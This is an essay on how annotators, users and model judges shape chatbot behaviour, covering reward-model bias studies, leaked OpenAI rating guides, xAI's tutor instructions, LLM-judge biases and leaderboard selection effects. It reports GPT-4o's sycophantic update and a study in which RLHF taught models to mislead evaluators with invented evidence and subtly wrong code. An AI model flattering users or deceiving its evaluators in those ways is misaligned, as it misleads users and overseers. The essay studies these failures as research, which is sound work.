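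Movva and colleagues argue that the results of the earlier one-word study may not carry over to realistic prompts. Christian and colleagues reply that searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens produced similar patterns. The objection still has force, because ordinary preference data contains few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, and a reward model probably relies more on its base model where it has little annotator data. On common requests, the annotators' influence may be much stronger.

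### Political opinions without political annotators

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matching topics, which GPT-3.5 had written. All three models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, but right-leaning statements about taxation scored higher than left-leaning ones.

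Left-leaning annotators are the obvious explanation for a reward model's left-leaning bias, so the researchers trained new reward models without any preference data. They used four datasets of true and false statements, on subjects such as science and everyday facts, and removed the small amount of political content they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the resulting reward models still favoured left-leaning statements. A simple model that saw only short runs of words showed a similar lean on one dataset but not on the other three, which suggests that wording explains the result for that one dataset.

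Fulay and colleagues do not determine why the reward models lean left. The base model is a plausible source, given Christian and colleagues' findings, and GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing statements for one side. A left-leaning reward model is therefore not by itself evidence that the annotators lean left.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with people's survey answers. The method extends *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), in which Santurkar and colleagues put questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to language models. Elle had seven reward models score every option for 493 such questions and converted the scores into percentages. The measure of a reward model's similarity to a group, like Occhipinti and colleagues', depends on how far probability would have to move along the scale of options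 to turn one set of percentages into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

Overall similarity depended mostly on the reward model, but the ranking of groups was fairly consistent across all seven models. Similarity was highest for people from the American South and people with less formal education, and lowest for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

These results are hard to reconcile with Fulay and colleagues', especially since two of their three reward models, UltraRM and one from the OpenAssistant project, are also among Elle's seven. The two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, because Southerners and people without degrees hold a wide range of political views. But the similarity score may also favour groups whose answers are evenly spread across the options. A reward model that barely distinguishes between four options gives each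 about 25%. Its similarity to a group split 40, 30, 20 and 10 would be 0.83, compared with 0.63 for a group split 70, 20, 10 and 0. The model would appear to share the first group's opinions only because that group's answers are more evenly spread. Scoring a model that always gives equal percentages would show how much of Elle's ranking this effect explains.

### From rewards to what chatbots write

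In Santurkar and colleagues' study of opinions in language models, as Fulay and colleagues summarise it, pretrained models leaned somewhat to the right and moved left after fine-tuning. Later work mostly agrees that finished models lean left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many studies that report a mild to strong left-leaning bias on polarised topics, along with some that found a smaller bias or right-leaning answers on particular issues. A shift during fine-tuning points to a cause in that stage, but it could be the demonstrations, the comparisons, the labelling instructions or the pretrained model underlying the reward model.

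Multiple-choice surveys are also a doubtful way to measure a chatbot's opinions. Elle cites Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that models may refuse to answer, give an invalid answer, or change their answer when the question's format changes. Reward models avoid the refusals because they score any text they receive. But people usually ask a chatbot to do things like draft a speech or explain a policy, and seldom ask it to tick "somewhat agree".

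Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested writing directly by asking seven models to write statements as a particular kind of person, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned position, and its labels closely matched those of human judges on a sample of 1,200. Models were better at writing for the side they chose in the multiple-choice version of the question only 51.5% of the time, hardly more than chance.

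That is good evidence against using surveys to predict how well a model can argue for a position. It is weaker evidence about the opinions a model expresses without being assigned a side, because the prompts specified which side to argue. Some models also followed nearly every instruction, so there was little difference between the two sides for a survey to predict.

Training on preferences made models easier to steer. Llama 2 models trained only on demonstrations produced the assigned position 81.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% after DPO and 90.3% for Meta's RLHF versions. The RLHF versions gained more on positions associated with liberals and women than on those associated with conservatives and men, so a conservative who wants help drafting an argument might benefit less from this training than a liberal. But Meta trained its versions on different data, so the comparison can't isolate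 the effect of RLHF or show whether annotators' politics contributed to the difference.

The RLHF models' statements also differed less in meaning, with semantic diversity up to 58.2% lower. A 2025 hypothesis is that such losses of variety come from annotators' preference for familiar text. If people choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, the reward model learns to score familiar text higher, and the starting model's most common answers become even more common.

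The ideal RLHF solution shows how strongly a preference for familiar answers could reduce variety. Suppose the starting model writes three equally good stories 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the reward includes 0.1 times the logarithm of each probability. With β also at 0.1, training squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. Liu and colleagues' result is consistent with this, but their models would also have become less varied if annotators had preferred one kind of statement for its content. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need comparisons between answers rated equally good that differ only in familiarity.

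## Reports on how feedback for deployed chatbots was collected and used

An audit can show that a reward model gives low scores to refusals or high scores to lists, but not what instructions its annotators followed. Journalists, unions and occasionally developers have described those instructions, and the conditions in which people apply them, for chatbots with millions of users. These reports can show that a practice existed, but measuring how much it changed the chatbot would require a second copy trained without it. A leaked guide is good evidence of what a company asked for, while one worker's experience may not be typical.

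### What Project Lily's annotators do

In Project Lily, hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. Cox based his account on instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system, some of the prompts, and an interview with a person who works on the prompts. An annotator reads a user's conversation, sometimes with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about that user, and writes a sentence on what the user wants. According to Punto Informatico, the annotator then compares four answers and notes at least three points on which they match or fall short of the behaviour OpenAI expects. The annotator scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing.

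Having annotators state the user's intent before they score answers should help with a weakness in InstructGPT's data, where annotators had to guess what a customer wanted. For example, one WildChat user typed a few words about buying a car from a junkyard. If one annotator writes that the user wants a price and another that the user wants a warning, OpenAI can see why they scored the same answer 3 and 6. But an annotator who misreads the prompt will probably misjudge all four answers.

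According to one of the guides, writing should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Annotators mark down flattery, too many emojis, a patronising tone and "AI-speak". OpenAI also wants more restrained, professional language, according to International Business Times Australia's summary of Cox's report. Tom's Hardware reports in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* that, under the rule on humanlike self-description, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like", which claims an experience it hasn't had.

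These are OpenAI's preferences, and the annotators' job is to apply them, the role Coyne calls extension. If ChatGPT uses fewer emojis after this training, we can infer little about whether the contractors like them. For the same reason, hiring a more varied group of contractors would change less than rewriting the guide would.

The contractor Cox interviewed said that the guides change often and have sometimes contradicted one another. When a guide changes, the old ratings follow a different standard from the new ones. Suppose annotators preferred an answer with emojis 60% of the time under an old guide and 20% under its replacement, and three-quarters of the data predates the change. The pooled preference is 50% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%), so a reward model trained on all of it would neither reward nor penalize emojis, which matches neither guide. OpenAI could avoid this by discarding or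 relabelling the old ratings, but whether it does so is not public.

Lily's annotators flag obvious factual mistakes but otherwise don't check facts, although they look more closely at medical, legal and financial answers without sources. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably assess accuracy. That would be a reasonable division of labour, since judging tone doesn't require knowing tax law. However, a well-written falsehood can still get a high score from Lily's annotators, and how much this affects the final model depends on the weight OpenAI gives to the other teams' work. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary of Cox's report, the leaked material doesn't identify the model being trained. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore compare a particular ChatGPT model before and after Lily.

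### Annotators who use AI, and one who chose bad answers

A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some contractors had lost their jobs for using a chatbot to do their work. Cox obtained further documents and interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

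OpenAI's projects employ reviewers to catch annotators who use AI. Under their instructions, reviewers may not use AI detection tools, which the instructions describe as unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers may not tell annotators what made them suspicious, and may not use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their grammar.

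Most of these clues are in the written comments, so an annotator who asks a chatbot for the scores and then explains them in their own words would be hard to catch. For a reward model, the scores may matter more than the comments. The checks could also remove honest annotators who write formulaic English.

Undetected use of AI matters because a model brings the same bias to every annotator's work. Suppose that annotators have no preference between a longer and a shorter answer of equal quality, but a chatbot picks the longer one 80% of the time. If 10% of annotators submit the chatbot's choice, the share of comparisons won by the longer answer rises from 50% to 53%, and OpenAI would mistake the increase for a human preference.

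A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were also rating answers. They are probably right about common prompts. If 99 of 100 annotators pick the better answer 80% of the time and the other picks it 20% of the time, the overall rate falls only to 79.4%. But if one annotator supplies most of the ratings, as might happen with an unusual language or a specialised subject, the same behaviour could reverse what the reward model learns.

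The two reports mix evidence of different kinds:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Annotators state the user's intent, then score and critique several answers | Leaked guides and rating system |
| Annotators should mark down flattery and humanlike self-description | Leaked guides |
| The guides change often and have contradicted one another | One anonymous contractor |
| The work on Lily pays over $50 an hour | One anonymous contractor |
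| Reviewers look for colleagues' use of AI | Leaked document and anonymous contractors |
| Contractors lose work for using AI | Two anonymous contractors, and a statement by Mercor, which employs some of them |
| A contractor chose the worst answers on purpose | That contractor, anonymously |
| Personal details can get past OpenAI's privacy filter | Statement by OpenAI |
| Anthropic also uses human review to improve its models | Statement by Anthropic |

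Mercor says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI, which makes the removals hard to doubt. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time", but nobody has published a count, so it is unclear how common this is. OpenAI gave no detailed reply in Cox's second report, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

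Ordinary users also supply feedback, with no guide to follow and no reviewer to check it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how feedback went wrong in unusual detail for a developer.

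The reward in OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

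This can happen without anybody's opinion changing. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than a frank one, while thumbs ratings score it 1 higher. With weights of 90% for the primary signal and 10% for thumbs ratings, the flattering answer scores 0.35 lower overall (−0.45 + 0.10). With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.10 higher (−0.30 + 0.40), so training encourages flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

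Users' clicks differ from annotators' comparisons because only users who choose to click are counted, they usually see one answer, and they aren't instructed to value accuracy. They also react immediately, so someone who asks whether to quit a job may click thumbs-up on "trust your instincts" and regret it a month later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

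OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which compared a small share of users given the new model with other users, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, experienced model designers familiar with the Model Spec, thought the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It decided to release the update because of the positive signals from users.

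The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had just added to the reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should do well on that measure whether it has become more useful or just more flattering. The testers used a different standard, which is probably why some of them noticed something wrong.

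OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it had changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Letting staff overrule users seems more important than early access for volunteers, who may share the tastes that misled the A/B test. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI went back to treating users' clicks as evidence after treating them almost as authority.

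OpenAI's account is strong evidence that it added the thumbs signal, since the company was describing its own mistake. It is weaker evidence that the signal caused the flattery, because restoring the old version removed all the changes at once and couldn't show which was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Retraining the April model without the thumbs data would have shown whether that data was responsible, but OpenAI has published no such test. The explanation is plausible because earlier data linked human preferences to flattery.

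### xAI's instructions on politics

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls the annotators of its chatbot Grok "AI tutors". In 2025 Business Insider reported on the documents that introduced them to the job. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, summarises what they contained. Tutors were to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but it should also avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which also relies on Business Insider, adds that reviewers were to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

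Many editors would accept the rule against false balance, but somebody has to decide which debates have only one reasonable side, and tutors with different politics would draw up different lists. Asking tutors to look for one side's faults creates a separate bias, even if they judge each case honestly. If 100 answers slipped into progressive slogans and 100 into conservative ones, tutors looking for progressive slogans might catch 80 of those and only 40 of the conservative ones. The reward model would then learn to penalize progressive slogans more heavily. The phrases Snoswell cites do not show whether xAI also listed conservative faults.

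Snoswell's article includes no reply from xAI about the tutors' instructions. The company's general position is that Grok is committed to "political neutrality" and to being "maximally truth-seeking", as The Decoder reports in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

The New York Times tested how system prompts affected Grok's politics by asking it 41 political questions under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. By July 11, 2025, the prompt updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, as FlowingData notes in *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A developer can therefore change a chatbot's politics quickly without collecting any new ratings, so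 a change in Grok's opinions can't be attributed to xAI's tutors without first ruling out the prompt.

In September 2025 xAI also dismissed 500 people who had worked on training Grok, saying it no longer needed most generalist tutors, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). It planned a tenfold increase in its team of specialists in subjects such as medicine and finance. Specialists should be better at spotting factual errors in their fields, but their expertise gives them no special authority on abortion or taxation. The earlier documents may not describe what xAI asks of these specialists.

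### Working against the clock

Annotators need enough time to apply even a good guide. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their work.

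The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, represents employees and contractors of Google's parent company. It carried out the study with TechEquity, which campaigns for workers' rights in the technology industry. Both groups have an interest in showing that conditions are bad, but they have access to workers whose contracts discourage them from talking to outsiders. The executive summary doesn't explain how the 160 people were recruited. If they came through the union's contacts, dissatisfied workers were probably more likely to take part, so the percentages are better read as complaints from a sizeable group than as estimates for the whole workforce.

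The survey also covers people who do work other than comparing chatbot answers, including an interviewee who rates Google's search results. The survey's median wage was $15 an hour, less than a third of what the Lily contractor reported, so conditions evidently differ widely between projects.

Other reporting supports the complaint about time. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes an account of a contractor who rated Google's AI products and had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes. If a task like Lily's had that limit and each of the four answers was 400 words long, reading them at 240 words a minute would take almost seven minutes, leaving the annotator about three minutes to state the user's intent, check any facts, choose four scores and justify them.

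Under that pressure, people probably rely on what they can see quickly. An annotator notices headings and a confident tone in seconds, but may need ten minutes to find out that a cited court case doesn't exist. Time limits could therefore cause systematic errors as well as careless ones, by favouring answers that look good. This mechanism differs from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposal that stress makes annotators prefer comforting answers, and is easier to test. A developer could give the same comparisons to two randomly assigned groups with different time limits, and see whether the hurried group chose polished but wrong answers more often. The union's survey records how workers feel about their deadlines but doesn't measure how the deadlines affected their ratings.

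### Did "delve" come from annotators' English?

ChatGPT became known for overusing certain words, especially "delve". In 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that this came from annotators its developer had hired in African countries such as Nigeria, where the word is more common in formal English.

The explanation requires that the word is more common in those annotators' English, that enough of them worked on the model, and that they used the word in demonstrations or preferred answers containing it. The second condition has the weakest support. At most one respondent to OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's contractors could have been Nigerian. But most of the contractors didn't reply, and OpenAI has not published a similar survey of the people who later trained ChatGPT.

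In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2025) found no evidence that the model's architecture, the training algorithm or the training text explained the overuse of words such as "delve". A comparison of models was consistent with a role for RLHF, but in an exploratory experiment people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other overused words. Their later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), imitated the feedback process and found that participants systematically preferred versions of a text that contained certain overused words.

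These results make it more likely that human feedback contributed to the vocabulary, but they don't establish that dialect did. People anywhere might choose "delve" over "look at" because it sounds more educated, particularly when they have little time to judge the content. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing annotators in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States pairs of answers that differ only in that word. If all three groups preferred "delve", moving the work to another country would not have prevented the word's frequent use.

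### A government sets terms

Large customers can also try to influence what developers reward. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents this as protection from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, as Axios reports in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

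According to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, with an exception for national security systems. The word "intentionally" matters because a model can have a political lean that its developer never intended. Fulay and colleagues' reward models, for example, favoured left-leaning statements although nobody had trained them on political preferences. Instructing annotators to search for one side's ideology, whichever side it is, is much easier to call intentional.

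The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance and agencies another 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Akin's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The guidance came out in December 2025, about three weeks late, which gave agencies until March 2026. Under the order, vendors can show compliance partly by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. None of these has to include the labelling instructions, so an agency could receive all of them and still not know what annotators had rewarded.

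A vendor might also satisfy the government without changing its annotation. System prompts alone changed Grok's answers, so a company could write a separate prompt for federal agencies and keep the same model. If it instead changed the annotators' guide and sold one model to everybody, the government's terms would also affect private users, even though the order does not apply to the private market.

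## How evaluations repeat the biases of training

Suppose two models are equally good, but one has learned to write in a style that the judges like. If that style adds 0.85 to the model's Bradley–Terry score, its probability of winning a comparison is 1/(1 + e^−0.85) ≈ 0.70. Collecting more judgements makes the estimate of this win rate more precise but doesn't remove the effect of style.

New judges with the same taste would also prefer the model 70% of the time. Suppose that 0.60 of the 0.85 comes from a taste shared by the whole annotator pool, and 0.25 from quirks of the people who produced the training data. Held-out annotators from the same pool would then prefer the model in 65% of comparisons. The drop from 70% to 65% reveals overfitting to individuals, but the remaining lead, which comes from shared taste, could still be mistaken for quality. InstructGPT's held-out test had this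 weakness because both groups of annotators came from the same vendors.

The win rate doesn't separate taste from quality either. A model that is better by 0.85 and has no style advantage also wins 70% of the time, but an equally good model wins only half the time if its rival has the style that judges prefer. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to vary the style deliberately or measure quality without relying on the judges' impressions.

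### Confident answers and hurried evaluators

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did both. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to answer normally, cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. These are the rates of factual error after leaving out refusals:

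| Hidden instruction | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

A developer relying on the crowdworkers would conclude that making a cautious model authoritative had cut its factual errors by more than two-thirds, but the researchers found that errors had doubled. Part of this increase may come from length, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

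The researchers' percentages seem to be based on only 50 to 60 answers each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The researchers also knew their own hypothesis and don't claim that their ratings were unbiased. But neither problem is likely to explain why, in the authoritative answers, they found about eleven times as many errors as the crowdworkers did.

Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and earned 60 pence for each pair of answers. Median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, they also had to check both answers for several other kinds of error.

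Asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Annotators marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the mismatch didn't affect whether the claims were true. Their poor general impression of the answers seems to have affected their judgement of the facts. When other annotators gave a single overall score, factual errors lowered it much less than refusals did.

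More assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. This fits the idea that RLHF increases assertiveness, but the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork to judge each answer within three minutes, and 10 students with programming experience to judge each program within ten. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions and earned more for correct judgements.

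| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, human ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. To compare wrong outputs fairly, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After RLHF, the question-answering model's made-up evidence was more convincing to people, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, but wrong programs often passed every test they wrote.

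The programming experiment shows how training and testing can share a weakness. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers designed the reward to imitate this habit. The model learned to pass simple tests, and the evaluators, who also used simple tests, approved more of its programs. When the researchers rewarded correct outputs in another version of the experiment, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, and that RLHF need not have this effect.

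The three-minute time limit probably made the results worse. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take more than 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so people could only skim them. Paid annotators may also work under tight limits, but someone who can read the whole passage should be harder to mislead.

Both experiments used models from around 2023, so their percentages do not estimate how often current models mislead people. Current models should make fewer simple mistakes, and programs can now verify more of the answers that developers reward. But current models' mistakes may be in work that takes an expert hours to check.

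### Language models as judges

A model judge can read the whole passage in seconds and costs less than a person, but it has its own biases. One is position bias, a tendency to prefer the first or the second answer in the prompt because of where it appears. If coming first adds 0.4 to the score, one of two equally good answers will win 60% of the time when it is first and 40% when it is second. Developers can have the model judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which gives 50% in this example.

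Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a judge's preference for long answers or for its own writing (self-preference), because it changes only the answers' positions. Correcting these biases requires estimating what the judge would have chosen without them.

AlpacaEval 2.0 makes such a correction for length. The test compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model, using a version of GPT-4 as the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. For each prompt, they measure how much longer the tested model's answer is than the baseline's and divide this by the typical spread of such differences. A function called tanh then flattens extreme values, so that an enormous difference counts only a little more than a large one. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

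log-odds of preferring the model = model term + length term + prompt term

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and the prompt term lets that advantage vary with the prompt's difficulty. The corrected win rate is the judge's predicted preference with the length term set to zero, averaged over the prompts.

Suppose the model term is 0.20, the length term is typically 0.65 and the prompt term is zero. The total is 0.85, so the model wins about 70% of comparisons. Without the length term, it wins 55%, so most of its apparent lead came from length.

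But some of that lead may have been deserved. For example, one answer about applying for a grant may be longer than another because it includes the deadline. If the judge prefers answers with such details, and they are usually longer, the regression will attribute much of the preference to length and remove it. The correction also leaves in place any preference for headings, a confident tone or familiar phrases that doesn't vary with length.

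Self-preference can extend to models trained on the judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each model's answers, then had GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judge the students' answers to new prompts.

Their score shows how much better a student does with the judge that taught it. For example, if GPT-4o prefers its own student in 62% of comparisons with Gemini's student, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 38%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is 24% above that average. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 24% above average, so the score for the pair is 24%. They ran the experiment with two different student models:

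| Teachers, who were also the judges | Score with Mistral 7B students | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the problem is widespread, although both high-scoring pairs include Gemini. A score near zero doesn't mean that the judges are unbiased. If GPT-4o and Llama both preferred GPT-4o's student 70% of the time because they both favored its style, the score would be exactly zero. The method detects biases that differ between judges, so it misses shared biases, as a held-out test does.

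The effect was weaker when the judge and teacher were less closely related. For the Mistral-based students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same companies. The effect was also weaker, with a score of 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO. By this measure, AI feedback transfers less of a judge's preferences than training on answers the judge wrote.

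The judges mostly couldn't recognise their students' writing. But a small classifier identified which of the three teachers had trained a student with 82.4% accuracy, so the students' answers did have distinctive features. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features. The score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that the judges had been responding partly to style. Removing formatting had a similar effect.

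Li and colleagues used comparisons that people had already judged to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related student than the student's rival. This bias was 17.8 points at first and barely changed, to 18.3, when they changed the judge's prompt. Calibrating the judge on a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. The judges in these experiments are now old, so the figures don't estimate the bias of current ones. But the conditions for leakage remain common. For example, the GPT-5 models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra would be related judges of its answers.

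*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested whether model judges favour the views of particular groups. It compared labels from three models with those of individual people on four datasets about toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models were at most about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than with another. They agreed more often with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but with non-White annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement with them much better than demographics did.

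Demographic bias may therefore be a smaller problem for model judges than Occhipinti and colleagues' results suggest. But Brown and colleagues also found that, within a dataset, the three models generally leaned towards the same groups, so replacing a judge with another company's model would probably not have changed this much.

### Choosing a model by its leaderboard score

Chatbot Arena uses public votes instead of model judges. A visitor enters a prompt and chooses between answers from two unnamed models, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into scores. The prompts come from visitors rather than developers, but developers can still use the votes to decide which model to release.

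Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested several private versions of a model on the Arena and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the leaderboard.

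Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model to the Arena, where one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052. A 17-point lead corresponds to winning only about 52% of comparisons, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

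LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores have overlapping margins of error. They do, and the selection works because of this random error, since a developer that can withhold scores can publish whichever one chance has raised. The margins were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would typically score two standard errors, or 20 points, above the true value.

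The two sides disagree more about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues give two figures for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replies that they chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and that new votes after release gradually remove this gain.

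New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove a real advantage in pleasing voters, which developers can also select for. Movva and colleagues found that the Arena's voters favour headings and lists and penalise refusals. If one of 27 versions has more headings and refuses less, it will keep winning votes after release. LMArena sees this selection as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it calls optimising for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". The benefit depends on how well those votes reflect what people need from a model.

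Companies can also learn from the Arena's data what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and fully open-source models another 8.9%. LMArena's figure of 40.9% for open models includes both kinds, so it is close to the 38.6% that Singh and colleagues' estimates add up to. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that any company may test private versions if there is capacity.

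Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gave limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the Arena itself. The result is still clear evidence that training on prompts like those in a test can raise the score without a similar improvement elsewhere.

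The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed another way a leaderboard can mislead. Meta's Maverick model reached second place, but users found the downloadable version worse than its rank suggested. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have submitted a different version, "optimized for conversationality". Meta replied publicly that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. That is normal during development, but one variant's score doesn't show how well another performs.

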